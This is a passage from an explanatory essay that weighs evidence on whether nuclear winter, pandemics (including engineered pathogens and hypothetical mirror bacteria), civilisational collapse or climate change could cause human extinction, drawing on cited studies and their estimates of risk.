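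Several of these choices raise the estimated death toll, because nobody in the model switches to hardier crops, moves farms to warmer land or builds greenhouses. Others lower it. The crop model leaves out killing frosts, the loss of pollinating insects and stronger ultraviolet light, and assumes there is always enough water for irrigation. The researchers also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and assume that food is rationed more efficiently than any real government could manage.

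The end of trade matters most in the smaller wars. The team calculated that stopping trade without a war would leave about 5% of people, roughly 350 million, short of food. The figure in the first row is lower, at 255 million, because people there also eat half of the animals' grain. Even with 47 Tg of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, wasted none and people ate all the crops now fed to animals. The 2.5 billion deaths in that row therefore depend partly on a forecast of how countries would behave. Cooperation helps much less in the largest war, where about 5.1 billion people would have no food even if people ate everything that households now throw away.

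### What official reviews have settled

The National Academies' committee did not settle the dispute over soot, since it ran no models of its own and, as Ross notes, largely avoided ranking the rival studies. It concluded that uncertainty grows with every link in the chain and is greatest about the fires and their emissions and about how societies would respond. Its main proposal was a set of projects in which different groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. The Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that the emphasis at the report's launch was on studying the range of possible outcomes and less on extreme cases. That would help a government plan, but extinction, if it is possible, would be among the extreme cases.

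A second review is under way at the United Nations, which last studied the subject in 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up a panel, now with 21 members, to examine the effects of nuclear war over days, weeks and decades. UNA-UK counted 144 countries in favour, with Britain, France and Russia voting against. The panel held a public consultation in New York in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event to the NPT Review Conference* (2026). The programme for a September conference in Geneva included a session on the panel's work. The panel is due to report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

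Masao Tomonaga, one of the panel's deputy chairs, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. After the first meeting, he said he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). Xia's results are among the most severe in the recent literature, but they do not support so strong a claim.

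### Who would be left

Xia's team modeled how many people would go without food, but its results also give a rough count of survivors. The countries in the study had about 6.7 billion people in 2010, the year it uses for its population figures. Subtracting the 5.3 billion without food in the largest war leaves 1.4 billion, and subtracting all the direct deaths as well leaves about 1 billion, or 15% of the 2010 population. To reach the XPT's threshold of 5,000 people, the population would have to shrink by a further factor of about 200,000.

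The count understates the death toll because it stops at the end of the second year. In the largest war, crop production is lowest in the third and fourth years, so more people would starve later, though by then there would also be far fewer to feed.

Survivors would be spread unevenly. Harvests fall most in the middle and high latitudes of the northern hemisphere, and in the largest war China, Russia and the United States each lose about 99% of their food calories. Australia does much better. Wheat supplies almost half of its calories once trade stops, and the simulated wheat harvest falls only slightly or even grows, because some of the land is currently too warm for wheat. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Australia alone has more than 25 million people, 5,000 times the XPT threshold.

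Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have studied islands like these as refuges from global catastrophes. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines New Zealand in more detail, looking for the crops that could feed the country through a nuclear winter. It assumes that all trade ends, even with Australia. It also leaves out food waiting for export, mostly milk powder and frozen meat, because this would soon run out.

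Food can also come from sources that need little sunlight. Candidates include mushrooms, seaweed, insects, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on methane or hydrogen. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce have led much of the work on these foods. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether people could live on balanced diets of them. Other work is at an earlier stage. In *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, researchers screened a concentrate made from red maple leaves for toxins, because leaves must be checked before people can safely rely on them.

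Xia's team left all of these foods out of its calculations. The team thought they could save lives if factories and farms were already producing them, but that switching to them by the second year would be hard. That difficulty is a serious problem for feeding billions of people, but it matters much less for extinction, because a tiny population needs very little food. At 1,911 calories a day, 5,000 people would eat about 10,000 tonnes of grain in ten years, which is less than many cargo ships carry in a single load.

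### Why most researchers doubt extinction, and what could prove them wrong

Most researchers who have studied the question judge that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly. To cause extinction, nuclear winter would have to make every habitat unlivable for longer than the people there could survive. In simulations, the winter is more severe in some places than in others, and it fades as the soot falls out of the sky. This judgement holds even if Los Alamos is wrong about the smoke, since about a billion people survive the second year in Xia's worst case.

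They could be wrong if the cold were deeper or longer than the models show. Countries could build larger arsenals, so a war could produce more smoke than the largest case modeled. The National Academies' report raises the possibility that spreading snow and ice would reflect more sunlight and keep the planet in ice age conditions long after the smoke had gone. The oceans could also hold temperatures down for decades because they cool and warm slowly. But once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, doubling it would not double the cooling, because little sunlight is left to block. The committee also pointed out that studies of the ocean's response rely on a single model.

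Several dangers could also combine in the places where the climate is mildest. Thinner ozone would let more ultraviolet light reach crops there, and the National Academies' review did not cover radioactive fallout. A study that leaves out one of these dangers might still be roughly right, but scientists have not tested how all of them together would affect a farm in New Zealand.

The refuges also depend on the rest of the world. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* (2025) warns that losing imported fuel and farm supplies could cause famine even on remote islands, regardless of any loss of sunlight. It suggests growing more food in and around cities to reduce the fuel needed for farming and delivery. Xia's team expects Australia and New Zealand to receive large numbers of refugees. Another country might also attack them, partly for their surplus food.

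Rationing could also fail. Xia assumes that food goes to people who will survive on it. After the largest war, most countries would have too little food to keep the average person alive, even at rest. If such a country shared its food equally, everyone in it might starve, including people who would have lived if the food had gone to fewer people. This could raise the death toll by hundreds of millions. Countries with enough food would still remain, so extinction would require something else to kill the people there, such as a second disaster or a long decline after their societies collapsed.

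## Could a pandemic kill everyone?

Distance alone protects people less well from a pandemic than from a nuclear winter. Soot from a nuclear war thins out as it spreads and eventually falls from the sky, but a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other microbe that causes disease) copies itself in the people it infects, and they can carry it to farms in New Zealand that no war would touch. Even so, no known disease looks able to kill everyone, and researchers who take the possibility seriously worry mainly about organisms that people might create.

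### What the disease would have to do

An extinction by disease would have to meet several conditions at once:

- The disease reaches almost everyone, including people on remote islands.
- It kills almost everyone it reaches, or leaves them unable to have children.
- People who try to isolate themselves fail.
- Vaccines, drugs and protective equipment fail too, or come too late.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) point out in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that known diseases meet some of these conditions one at a time. Some common infections reach more than 95% of a population, and a few diseases kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, but no known disease does both. If a disease infected 95% of humanity and killed everyone it infected, the other 5% would still be 410 million people, far above the XPT's threshold of 5,000.

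A pandemic that made people sterile would act more slowly than one that killed them. Infected people would live out their lives, so doctors would have decades to look for a treatment, and a small number of people who stayed fertile might be enough to prevent extinction.

Evolution tends to work against diseases that are both very deadly and very contagious. A microbe that quickly kills its host, or leaves the host too ill to meet anyone, has fewer chances to infect someone else, so milder strains often spread further. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe this as a pressure against the deadliest natural diseases but don't claim that it rules them out. The pressure is weaker if people fall ill long after they have passed the infection on. Rare genes may also protect some people.

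Human behaviour also makes extinction less likely, because people try harder to avoid a disease the deadlier it looks. Lockdowns and border closures slowed COVID-19 without stopping it, but that disease had killed only about 0.25% of humanity by the end of 2022, based on figures in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023). A government facing a disease that killed half its patients would have much stronger reasons to keep its borders shut, and an island would only need to keep infected travellers out.

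### What past epidemics did

The 1918 influenza came closest to reaching everyone. It spread to virtually every human community and killed more than 50 million people, by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures. That was roughly 3% of the world's population, if about 1.8 billion people were alive at the time. The sixth-century plague of Justinian killed a larger share, more than 10%. Smallpox may have killed 500 million people in the 20th century, but those deaths were spread over decades, and the world's population kept growing.

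Some peoples in the Americas suffered far worse after Europeans began arriving in 1492. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report population losses of 86% for the Massachusett, 95% for the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% for the Western Abenaki. These groups had no immunity to the new diseases, several of which could strike at once. The three cases show that disease can destroy a society almost completely, although the researchers picked them as the most striking examples. Losing 98% of the world's population today would leave 164 million people alive.

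Extinctions of other species offer a different kind of evidence. Smith and colleagues searched a 2004 edition of the Red List, the international register of threatened species, for extinctions linked to infectious disease. They found 25 out of 724, or under 4%, according to *Wildlife Mortality Investigation and Disease Research*. They also found disease listed as a threat to 223 of 2,852 critically endangered species, just under 8%. Few of these cases were well documented, so disease may not have contributed to all of them.

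The true share could also be higher. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, conclude that biologists may have underestimated the role of disease in past extinctions. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* explains that disease is hard to spot when it acts together with other pressures. Biologists published the first definitive case of extinction by disease only in 1996, after a parasite killed the last population of a Polynesian tree snail. *One Health, emerging infectious diseases and wildlife* describes that case and also attributes the loss of about a third of Hawaii's honeycreepers, a group of small birds, to infectious agents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of one mammal that disease drove extinct, a rat on Christmas Island.

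The snail, the birds and the rat all lived on islands, and it is much easier for a disease to reach every member of a species on one island than to reach every human. These cases show that disease can cause extinction, but they are little help in estimating how likely that is for humans, who live almost everywhere on land and can study what is killing them.

### Wildfire and stealth

The argument from evolution is weaker for engineered pathogens. Natural selection favours whatever spreads, but a person who wants to do harm can look for weaknesses in human defences. Gopal and colleagues think such a person could find combinations that nature would be extremely unlikely to produce.

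A few people have wanted to cause human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons with that express aim. But as of 2017, they judged that no group outside a government had ever been capable of causing a biological catastrophe, and they found no evidence that any state had directly tried to build a weapon that could end humanity.

Gopal and colleagues describe two ways in which a severe pandemic could bring down civilisation. In their "Wildfire" scenario, the disease is visibly deadly and so contagious that it infects even workers who take precautions. Most people can stay at home, but only while others deliver food and water, keep the power on and enforce the law. If too many of those workers die or refuse to work, households run out of supplies. People then leave home to find food, which spreads the disease and disrupts services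 further.

Fear alone could start this. Workers who have seen reports of colleagues infecting their families may stay at home even while cases are falling. N95 masks would not reassure them much. In theory the masks block 95% of fine particles, but in practice they block 57% to 90% of coronavirus particles, depending on how well people wear them. Vaccines would probably come too late. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of scientists sequencing it, whereas the United States aims to have vaccines widely available within 130 days of sequencing a new threat.

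Gopal and colleagues would therefore give essential workers hoods or masks that supply filtered or sterilised air. They want this equipment to cost about $200 a person each year, the same as a supply of N95 masks, and to need no special fitting. Everyone else could then wait at home until there was enough equipment for them too.

In Wildfire, the fear that keeps workers away from power stations also keeps people apart, which makes extinction less likely. Gopal and colleagues expect most international trade to stop, so fewer ships would carry the disease to islands. But they estimate that losing the workers who make and distribute fertiliser would starve 3 billion people. In the layered model, this mainly raises the chance that an outbreak becomes a global catastrophe, and has much less effect on the chance that a catastrophe leaves no survivors.

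In the "Stealth" scenario, people don't isolate themselves because they don't know there is a threat. A virus with mild symptoms or none infects most of humanity within months, and the serious illness begins years later. By the time people start dying, many essential workers already carry the virus, and society collapses unless scientists find a treatment in time.

This scenario is more worrying for extinction because it removes both early warning and isolation. But "most of humanity" is well short of everyone, and people with little outside contact might escape infection. Once others fell ill, the uninfected would have strong reason to avoid them. If researchers discovered the virus early, the long delay would also give them time to work on it.

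Gopal and colleagues propose detecting it early by sequencing the genetic material in sewage from aircraft and airports. A computer would look for any sequence that was becoming steadily more common, because any pathogen has to multiply to cause a pandemic. Persuading people might be harder, because governments would have to ask for costly precautions against an infection that had not yet put anyone in hospital.

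Their estimates of likelihood vary with the source of the pathogen:

| Source of a Wildfire pandemic | Estimated chance per year | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | From negligible to 0.1% | None |
| Accident | Mostly 1% to 9% | A state weapons programme is working with such a pathogen |
| Deliberate release | From a few per cent to a little over 10% | The knowledge is widely available, and people can still order DNA without safety checks |

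At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of at least one such event in 50 years is 39%, and at 10% a year it is over 99%. These estimates depend heavily on conditions that nobody has shown to hold today, though Gopal and colleagues expect advances in biology and AI to spread the knowledge. The estimates are also for pandemics that could cause collapse, not necessarily extinction.

### Mirror bacteria

Both scenarios involve diseases that pass from person to person. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about a hypothetical organism that might be able to spread without people.

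Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and could not reverse all of those molecules at once.

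*Confronting risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), argues that what normally keeps bacteria in check depends heavily on molecules fitting together. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror bacteria. In experiments, mirror-image proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria that entered the same way might survive and multiply. They might not need to be adapted to a particular host, so they could threaten people, animals and plants.

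Outside the body, these bacteria might also have few natural enemies. The viruses that infect other bacteria could not infect them. Many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them, and most antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not affect them. The bacteria could then settle in soil and water and infect people again and again.

If this is right, several of the protections against extinction would fail together. The trade-off between killing and spreading would do little to limit a bacterium that can live without its victims. Closing a border stops infected travellers but not wild animals or contaminated soil. Doctors might develop drugs for people, but Adamala and colleagues see no way to protect whole ecosystems. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, in their classification of the final stage of extinction, call a disease that people carry a vector risk. Mirror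 bacteria would be closer to a ubiquity risk and, if they killed enough crops, to a habitat risk as well.

Adamala and colleagues say only that they "cannot rule out" deadly infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They don't predict human extinction or give a probability for any outcome. According to the technical report published alongside their article, mirror organisms could "directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction" (quoted in McCarty and Moorhouse, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). Humans are not obviously vulnerable in that sense, because they are numerous and spread across the world.

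Much of the biology is open to dispute. A mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes. British science advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might make it harder for the bacterium to infect normal cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. Adamala and colleagues answer that a bacterium may not need special means of infection if nothing stops it from multiplying once inside the body. It is unknown which of these effects would be stronger.

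The US National Academies held a workshop on these questions in September 2025. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record a wide range of opinion on how immune systems would respond to mirror organisms. Participants also asked whether mirror organisms could survive in nature and whether predators would eat them. One speaker said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking. Others warned that biologists' knowledge of survival in the wild comes mostly from species that survived, and that the fossil record contains many that died out. The proceedings report the views of individual speakers, not conclusions reached by the Academies.

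There is more agreement about what to do. John Glass, one of the scientists behind the warning, says pretty much everyone thinks creating mirror life would be "a very, very bad idea" (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Some of those who signed the warning had spent years working toward mirror life. The benefits look small, so the case for stopping doesn't require much confidence that disaster would follow. Chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules for medicines without a living mirror cell. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), a summary of an expert roundtable, also distinguishes these molecules from organisms that reproduce, so that a ban on the organisms would not stop useful research.

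WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and that treatments would be limited. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. The board also wrote that mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity", according to the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute that is convening a working group on policy.

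Together, these statements are weaker evidence than they would be if they were fully independent. WHO relies largely on the 2024 analysis and repeats its estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away. A Think Global Health article by two of the scientists who gave the warning gives a range of 10 to 30 years, as does *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND.

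Governments have done less, and at the end of July 2026 they had not yet set out policy responses, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*. Another RAND report, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, makes prevention the goal and treats countermeasures as a limited fallback. Putting prevention first makes sense if the warning is even roughly right, because nobody could remove a bacterium that had settled in the world's soil.

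### Putting a number on it

Millett and Snyder-Beattie made three rough estimates of the risk of extinction from biological weapons and dangerous research. They did so before the mirror-life warning, and they stressed that the results were first guesses. Over a century, the figures are:

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic | 2%, or 1 in 50 |
| Survey, natural pandemic | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
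| Laboratory research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Past terrorist attacks | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Past wars | About 1 in 20,000 |

The survey figures are medians from an informal poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, and they cover the period to 2100. The people who chose to attend may have been unusually worried, and nobody had tested how well they judged probabilities.

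To estimate the risk from laboratory research, Millett and Snyder-Beattie began with a consultancy's estimate that accidents in one kind of influenza research in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four because they assumed a quarter of the research took place in the United States. This gave a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would end in extinction or an equally permanent disaster, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

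The last two rows come from a power law, a pattern in which deaths and frequency keep a fixed relationship at every scale:

P(an attack kills more than *x* people) = 1 / *x*^*a*

Earlier studies of terrorism with biological and chemical weapons estimated *a* at about 0.5, so attacks with ten times as many deaths are about three times rarer. This gives a 0.0014% chance that a given attack kills more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that there is one attack a year and that one in ten attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, for instance because society broke down. The resulting extinction risk is 0.00014% a year.

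They did the same for war, using 97 wars between 1820 and 1997 and a value of 0.41 for *a*. On this model, about 0.01% of wars would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons are responsible for a tenth of the wars on that scale, and, as before, that one in ten of those ends in extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 0.00005% a year.

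Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted these numbers to compare costs, where being wrong by a factor of ten might not matter. They supposed that spending $250 billion on health systems over a century would cut the risk of extinction by 1%. If everyone who might live in the next 1.6 million years is counted, each year of life saved would cost between about 12 cents and $1,600. Preventing attacks that kill tens of thousands would cost at least $250,000 per year of life saved. The low cost of reducing extinction risk depends on valuing future generations, as Parfit did. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits by 5% a year, their two lower-risk models gave costs of $190,000 or more per year of life.

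The power law is a weak guide to extinction because it extrapolates so far beyond the data. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents, of which only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. Those letters killed five people, and five billion deaths would be a billion times as many. When the extrapolation is this large, a small error in *a* changes the estimate a lot. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 divides the estimate by about nine, and lowering it to 0.4 multiplies the estimate by about nine.

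The formula also sets no upper limit on deaths. Read literally, it implies that 78% of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people would kill more than the world's entire population of 8.2 billion. The pattern must stop holding somewhere below that number, but records of small attacks can't show where. Those records also can't show what future technology will allow, which is why Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard their estimate as conservative and warn that it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

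However, one step in the estimate doesn't look conservative. An attack that killed 5 billion people today would leave 3.2 billion alive, and the estimate assumes a 10% chance that they would die out. If the right figure were 0.1%, the risk would be a hundred times lower. Both percentages are guesses about whether survivors could live through the breakdown of their societies, and neither is based on the power law or any record of past attacks.

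## Would the collapse of civilisation end in extinction?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie had to guess how often humanity would go extinct after an attack that killed billions and caused societies to collapse. Luisa Rodriguez tried to answer the same question in more detail, one type of catastrophe at a time, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020).

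She defines collapse as nearly all of the world's industrial farming, water supply, power, transport, communications and government failing together for more than six months. She asks only whether extinction would follow within about a generation. She doesn't estimate how likely the catastrophes are, and she sets aside cases where a second catastrophe hits the survivors or where they stagnate for centuries before dying out.

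### Three catastrophes

In the mildest case, a pandemic kills half of humanity but leaves buildings, roads and the climate undamaged. About 4 billion people survive. Most of the experts Rodriguez spoke to thought it exceedingly unlikely that critical systems would then fail everywhere. One reader of her post, however, expected industry to collapse much as in the Wildfire scenario and doubted that soldiers could replace the missing workers.

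If the systems did fail, the food in shops and warehouses would feed billions of people for a year at most. Rodriguez expects people to fight over it until perhaps 10 to 100 million are left. The remaining supplies might last them between a year and a decade or more, which would give them time to learn to farm, hunt and fish.

Rodriguez judges extinction "exceedingly unlikely" in this case, although even fit, well-equipped people can die for lack of local knowledge. More than 100 explorers on the Franklin expedition were stranded in the Arctic and slowly died because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez thinks more than 50 million of them would survive and be able to keep farming. Others could learn from them or from books. She found almost all the techniques that would have saved lost explorers in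 a popular survival manual.

In the next case, a nuclear war and the nuclear winter that follows kill 90% of people, leaving 800 million survivors with ruined infrastructure. They would eat leftover food stocks, then fish and farm where the cooling was mildest, mostly in the southern hemisphere. Rodriguez expects somewhere between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions to survive the famine and fighting.

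The survivors would also face radiation. A 1983 study estimated that a 10,000-megaton nuclear war would leave lethal fallout over about 30% of the northern hemisphere. Rodriguez scaled this down to 7.5%, based on the roughly 2,500 megatons in the American and Russian arsenals when she wrote. Because people live close together, millions or even billions could still live in that area. Abandoned nuclear reactors might also melt down, but Australia has only one, and most of the country would probably escape contamination. Rodriguez judges extinction "very unlikely".

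In the worst case, a war fought with both nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99% of people and leaves about 800,000. Food is less of a problem than in the milder cases because so few people would share what was left. Rodriguez roughly estimates that if nothing spoiled, even the scarcest supplies would last 50 years and grain would last for centuries, but spoilage would cut this to years or decades. The greater dangers are that people would be too scattered to form lasting communities, or that droughts, storms and disease would kill the survivors.

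She calls extinction "fairly unlikely" here too. (One sentence of the post says "fairly likely", but this looks like a slip, since her summary and conclusion both say the opposite.) However, she expects natural shocks to reduce the 800,000 to tens of thousands over the following decades, and elsewhere she estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Her expected population may therefore be small enough to make extinction the likelier outcome. Both judgements can hold, because people who had lived through decades of shocks would know how to feed themselves, but the margin of safety is smaller than "fairly unlikely" suggests.

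Rodriguez describes her work as a first step and records how long she spent on each part. She spent about an hour on whether scattered survivors could find each other and about an hour on natural shocks.

### How few people are enough?

A minimum viable population is the smallest group with a good chance of lasting. Rodriguez defines it genetically, as enough people to keep the genetic diversity needed to repopulate the Earth. She estimates that this would take 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. The 80,000 Hours podcast gives a figure of around 300 in its introduction to an interview with her.

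Inbreeding would make inherited diseases more common in a smaller group, but the group might still survive and grow. Rodriguez points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. This shows that a population can grow despite very narrow ancestry, but it is weaker evidence that 350 people could survive alone, because those ancestors lived among much larger populations.

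In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the smallest population that can survive often depends on how many people it takes to cooperate effectively, and may be much larger than the minimum set by genetics. If a village has too few people to plough, fish and look after the sick, more of them die, which leaves even fewer to do the work. Below a certain size, the population may shrink until nobody is left.

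Arnscheidt and colleagues give no number for this demographic minimum, though it greatly affects how many viable groups a population could form. On the genetic estimate, 800,000 people could form between 800 and 8,000 groups. If a group needed 20,000 people to cooperate effectively, a figure used here only for illustration, the same population could form at most 40.

Very small groups are also vulnerable to bad luck. If a band of ten people has four children in a generation, the chance that all four are the same sex is one in eight. Those children would then have to find partners elsewhere. If all 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten, none of the 80,000 bands would be viable alone, even though the total population would be hundreds of times the genetic minimum.

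Rodriguez estimated that if survivors were spread evenly over the world's land, a band of ten would find another within an area about the size of Oxfordshire, an English county. Groups of 100 would have to search an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Fires on high ground or salvaged radios would help them find each other, and some cars would run until the fuel went bad, after about five years for petrol and ten for diesel.

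Her estimate leaves out mountains and oceans and assumes that the groups want to meet. After a war with biological weapons, they might avoid strangers for fear of infection. Only a few groups need to join up for the species to continue, though, and she thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would all stay apart for a whole generation, because the benefits of living in a larger community would eventually outweigh the danger.

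### Many groups, one sky

To test her judgements, Rodriguez uses a simple formula. If each of *n* groups has the same chance *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, then:

P(extinction) = *p*^*n*

With 800,000 survivors and a 99% chance that any given group dies out, the results are:

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
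| 1,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 92% |

Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too pessimistic for the larger groups. She would go no higher than 90% for groups of 10,000, which lowers the chance of extinction to about 1 in 5,000. For groups of 100,000 she would go no higher than 80%, which gives a 17% chance of extinction.

The table uses the same *p* for groups of every size, although a band of 100 would die out much more easily than a town of 100,000. That is the only reason it seems to show that people are safest in tiny groups. The results are also very sensitive to *p*. If each of the 800 groups of 1,000 people had a 99.9% chance of dying out instead of 99%, the chance of extinction would rise from 0.03% to 45%. Because such a situation has never occurred, nobody can tell whether 99% or 99.9% is the better estimate.

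The assumption that the groups' fates are independent matters even more, as Rodriguez acknowledges. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of an event that kills all 800 groups at once. The chance of extinction is then just over 5%, more than 150 times the figure in the table, and adding more groups would barely reduce it. She thinks the groups' fates would be only weakly linked. A drought or contaminated well affects one region, and groups with little contact would not pass on diseases. But a nuclear winter would affect everyone to some degree, and survivors everywhere might share the same shock and distrust.

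### Surviving without recovering

Survivors might also live on for a very long time without ever rebuilding. This is Ord's unrecoverable collapse, an existential catastrophe without extinction.

Lost knowledge is one obstacle. Libraries would still hold instructions for many things, but modern industry also relies on skills and equipment spread across many countries. Arnscheidt and colleagues warn that societies often lose simpler methods once they adopt complicated ones, so survivors may be unable to fall back on them. In 80,000 Hours' interview collection *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Lewis Dartnell discusses how people could rediscover essential information. He wrote a book on the subject and helped supervise Rodriguez's work.

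Fuel may be harder to replace than knowledge. Arnscheidt and colleagues, citing Haydn Belfield and others, share Bostrom's worry about depleted fuels and add that the industrial revolution may have depended on using energy to obtain more energy. This is a good reason to expect a slower recovery, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible with wood, wind and water power. Survivors would at least find plenty of refined metal in the ruins.

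Farming could also be harder than it was for earlier farmers. The reader who expected industry to collapse relayed a concern that modern crop varieties may yield less than traditional ones without artificial fertiliser and pesticides. Hungry people might also hunt edible animals to extinction before the human population fell, leaving survivors with less to live on than early hunter-gatherers had. Large farming societies arose only after the climate became stable about 12,000 years ago, and survivors of a collapse later this century might have to start again in a less stable climate.

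A delay in recovery would by itself add little risk of extinction from natural hazards. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, reports an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the chance of natural extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that upper limit, the chance would be about 0.1% over 1,000 years of delay and 11% over 100,000 years. A society that needed 1,000 years to recover would therefore probably survive long enough to do so, but a natural disaster would eventually wipe out one that never recovered.

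### How shocks grow

Like Liu and colleagues, Arnscheidt and colleagues study the vulnerabilities of human systems as well as hazards. They treat the world's economies, governments and trade networks as one global system. They also add the ideas of amplification, in which a shock does far more damage than its direct impact, and latent risk, a danger that stays dormant until conditions change.

Amplification often happens on a small scale. In 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. When food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own people, which pushes prices up further. On a larger scale, such reactions might push the system so far from its normal state that it keeps changing even after the shock has passed. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare this to a ball that is knocked out of one valley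 and then rolls into another by itself.

They argue that three trends have made this more likely. Countries are more closely connected, with air passenger numbers rising from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. The world has also become less diverse, and relies on a few staple grains supplied by a few large companies and countries. Finally, most people now depend on technologies such as factory-made fertiliser to survive. Each trend has benefits, including protection against small shocks, but a shock too large for that protection could cause all countries to fail at once.

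Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, study the pressures behind "polycrisis", a state in which several crises make each other worse. In an earlier model by Lawrence and others, slow stresses weaken a system until a sudden trigger tips it into crisis. This helps explain why a drought or bank failure might do little harm in one decade and a great deal in another.

These arguments make a strong case that disasters could grow into a global collapse, but a weaker one that the last survivors would die. Once ships stopped sailing and people stopped flying, many of the links that spread the damage would be gone. The people most likely to survive are those who depended least on the global system. In the layered model, connectedness mainly raises the chance that a disaster becomes global, and may even make the final stage less likely. Arnscheidt and colleagues call extinction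 "a high bar", but reply that a catastrophe could lead to it without making the whole Earth uninhabitable, by leaving people so few and so scattered that they die out later.

### Climate worst cases

Climate change shows both the appeal of this view and its difficulties. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, call for research into whether warming could lead to worldwide collapse or extinction, which they describe as "a dangerously underexplored topic". They give four reasons for concern:

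- Changes in climate played a part in the collapse of past societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
- Warming could help cause other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
- It could put many systems under stress at once, until they fail together.
- It could leave people less able to recover from a different catastrophe.

The estimates they used put the world on course for 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100. They also cited an 18% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5 °C. Four regions grow 87% of the world's maize, and the yearly chance that they lose more than a tenth of their production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. In a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with 30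 million now.

None of these figures describes extinction. Losing a tenth of the maize could contribute to famine and war, but billions of people would still have food. More extreme possibilities are much less certain. In one simulation, high levels of carbon dioxide break up low clouds that reflect sunlight, adding about 8 °C of warming. Kemp and colleagues describe such feedbacks as "largely speculative", and they do not model the most important question for extinction, which is whether people could still live in the coolest parts of so hot a planet.

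Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie answered Kemp and colleagues in a letter, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that researchers should study the worst cases, but disputed that researchers neglect these cases and warned against exaggerating the likelihood of calamity. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp and colleagues objected that counting how often studies use high-emission scenarios is a poor measure of how well researchers understand catastrophe. This seems right, because a study can use a high-emission scenario and still cover only one crop in one country, leaving out what happens when trade and governments fail too.

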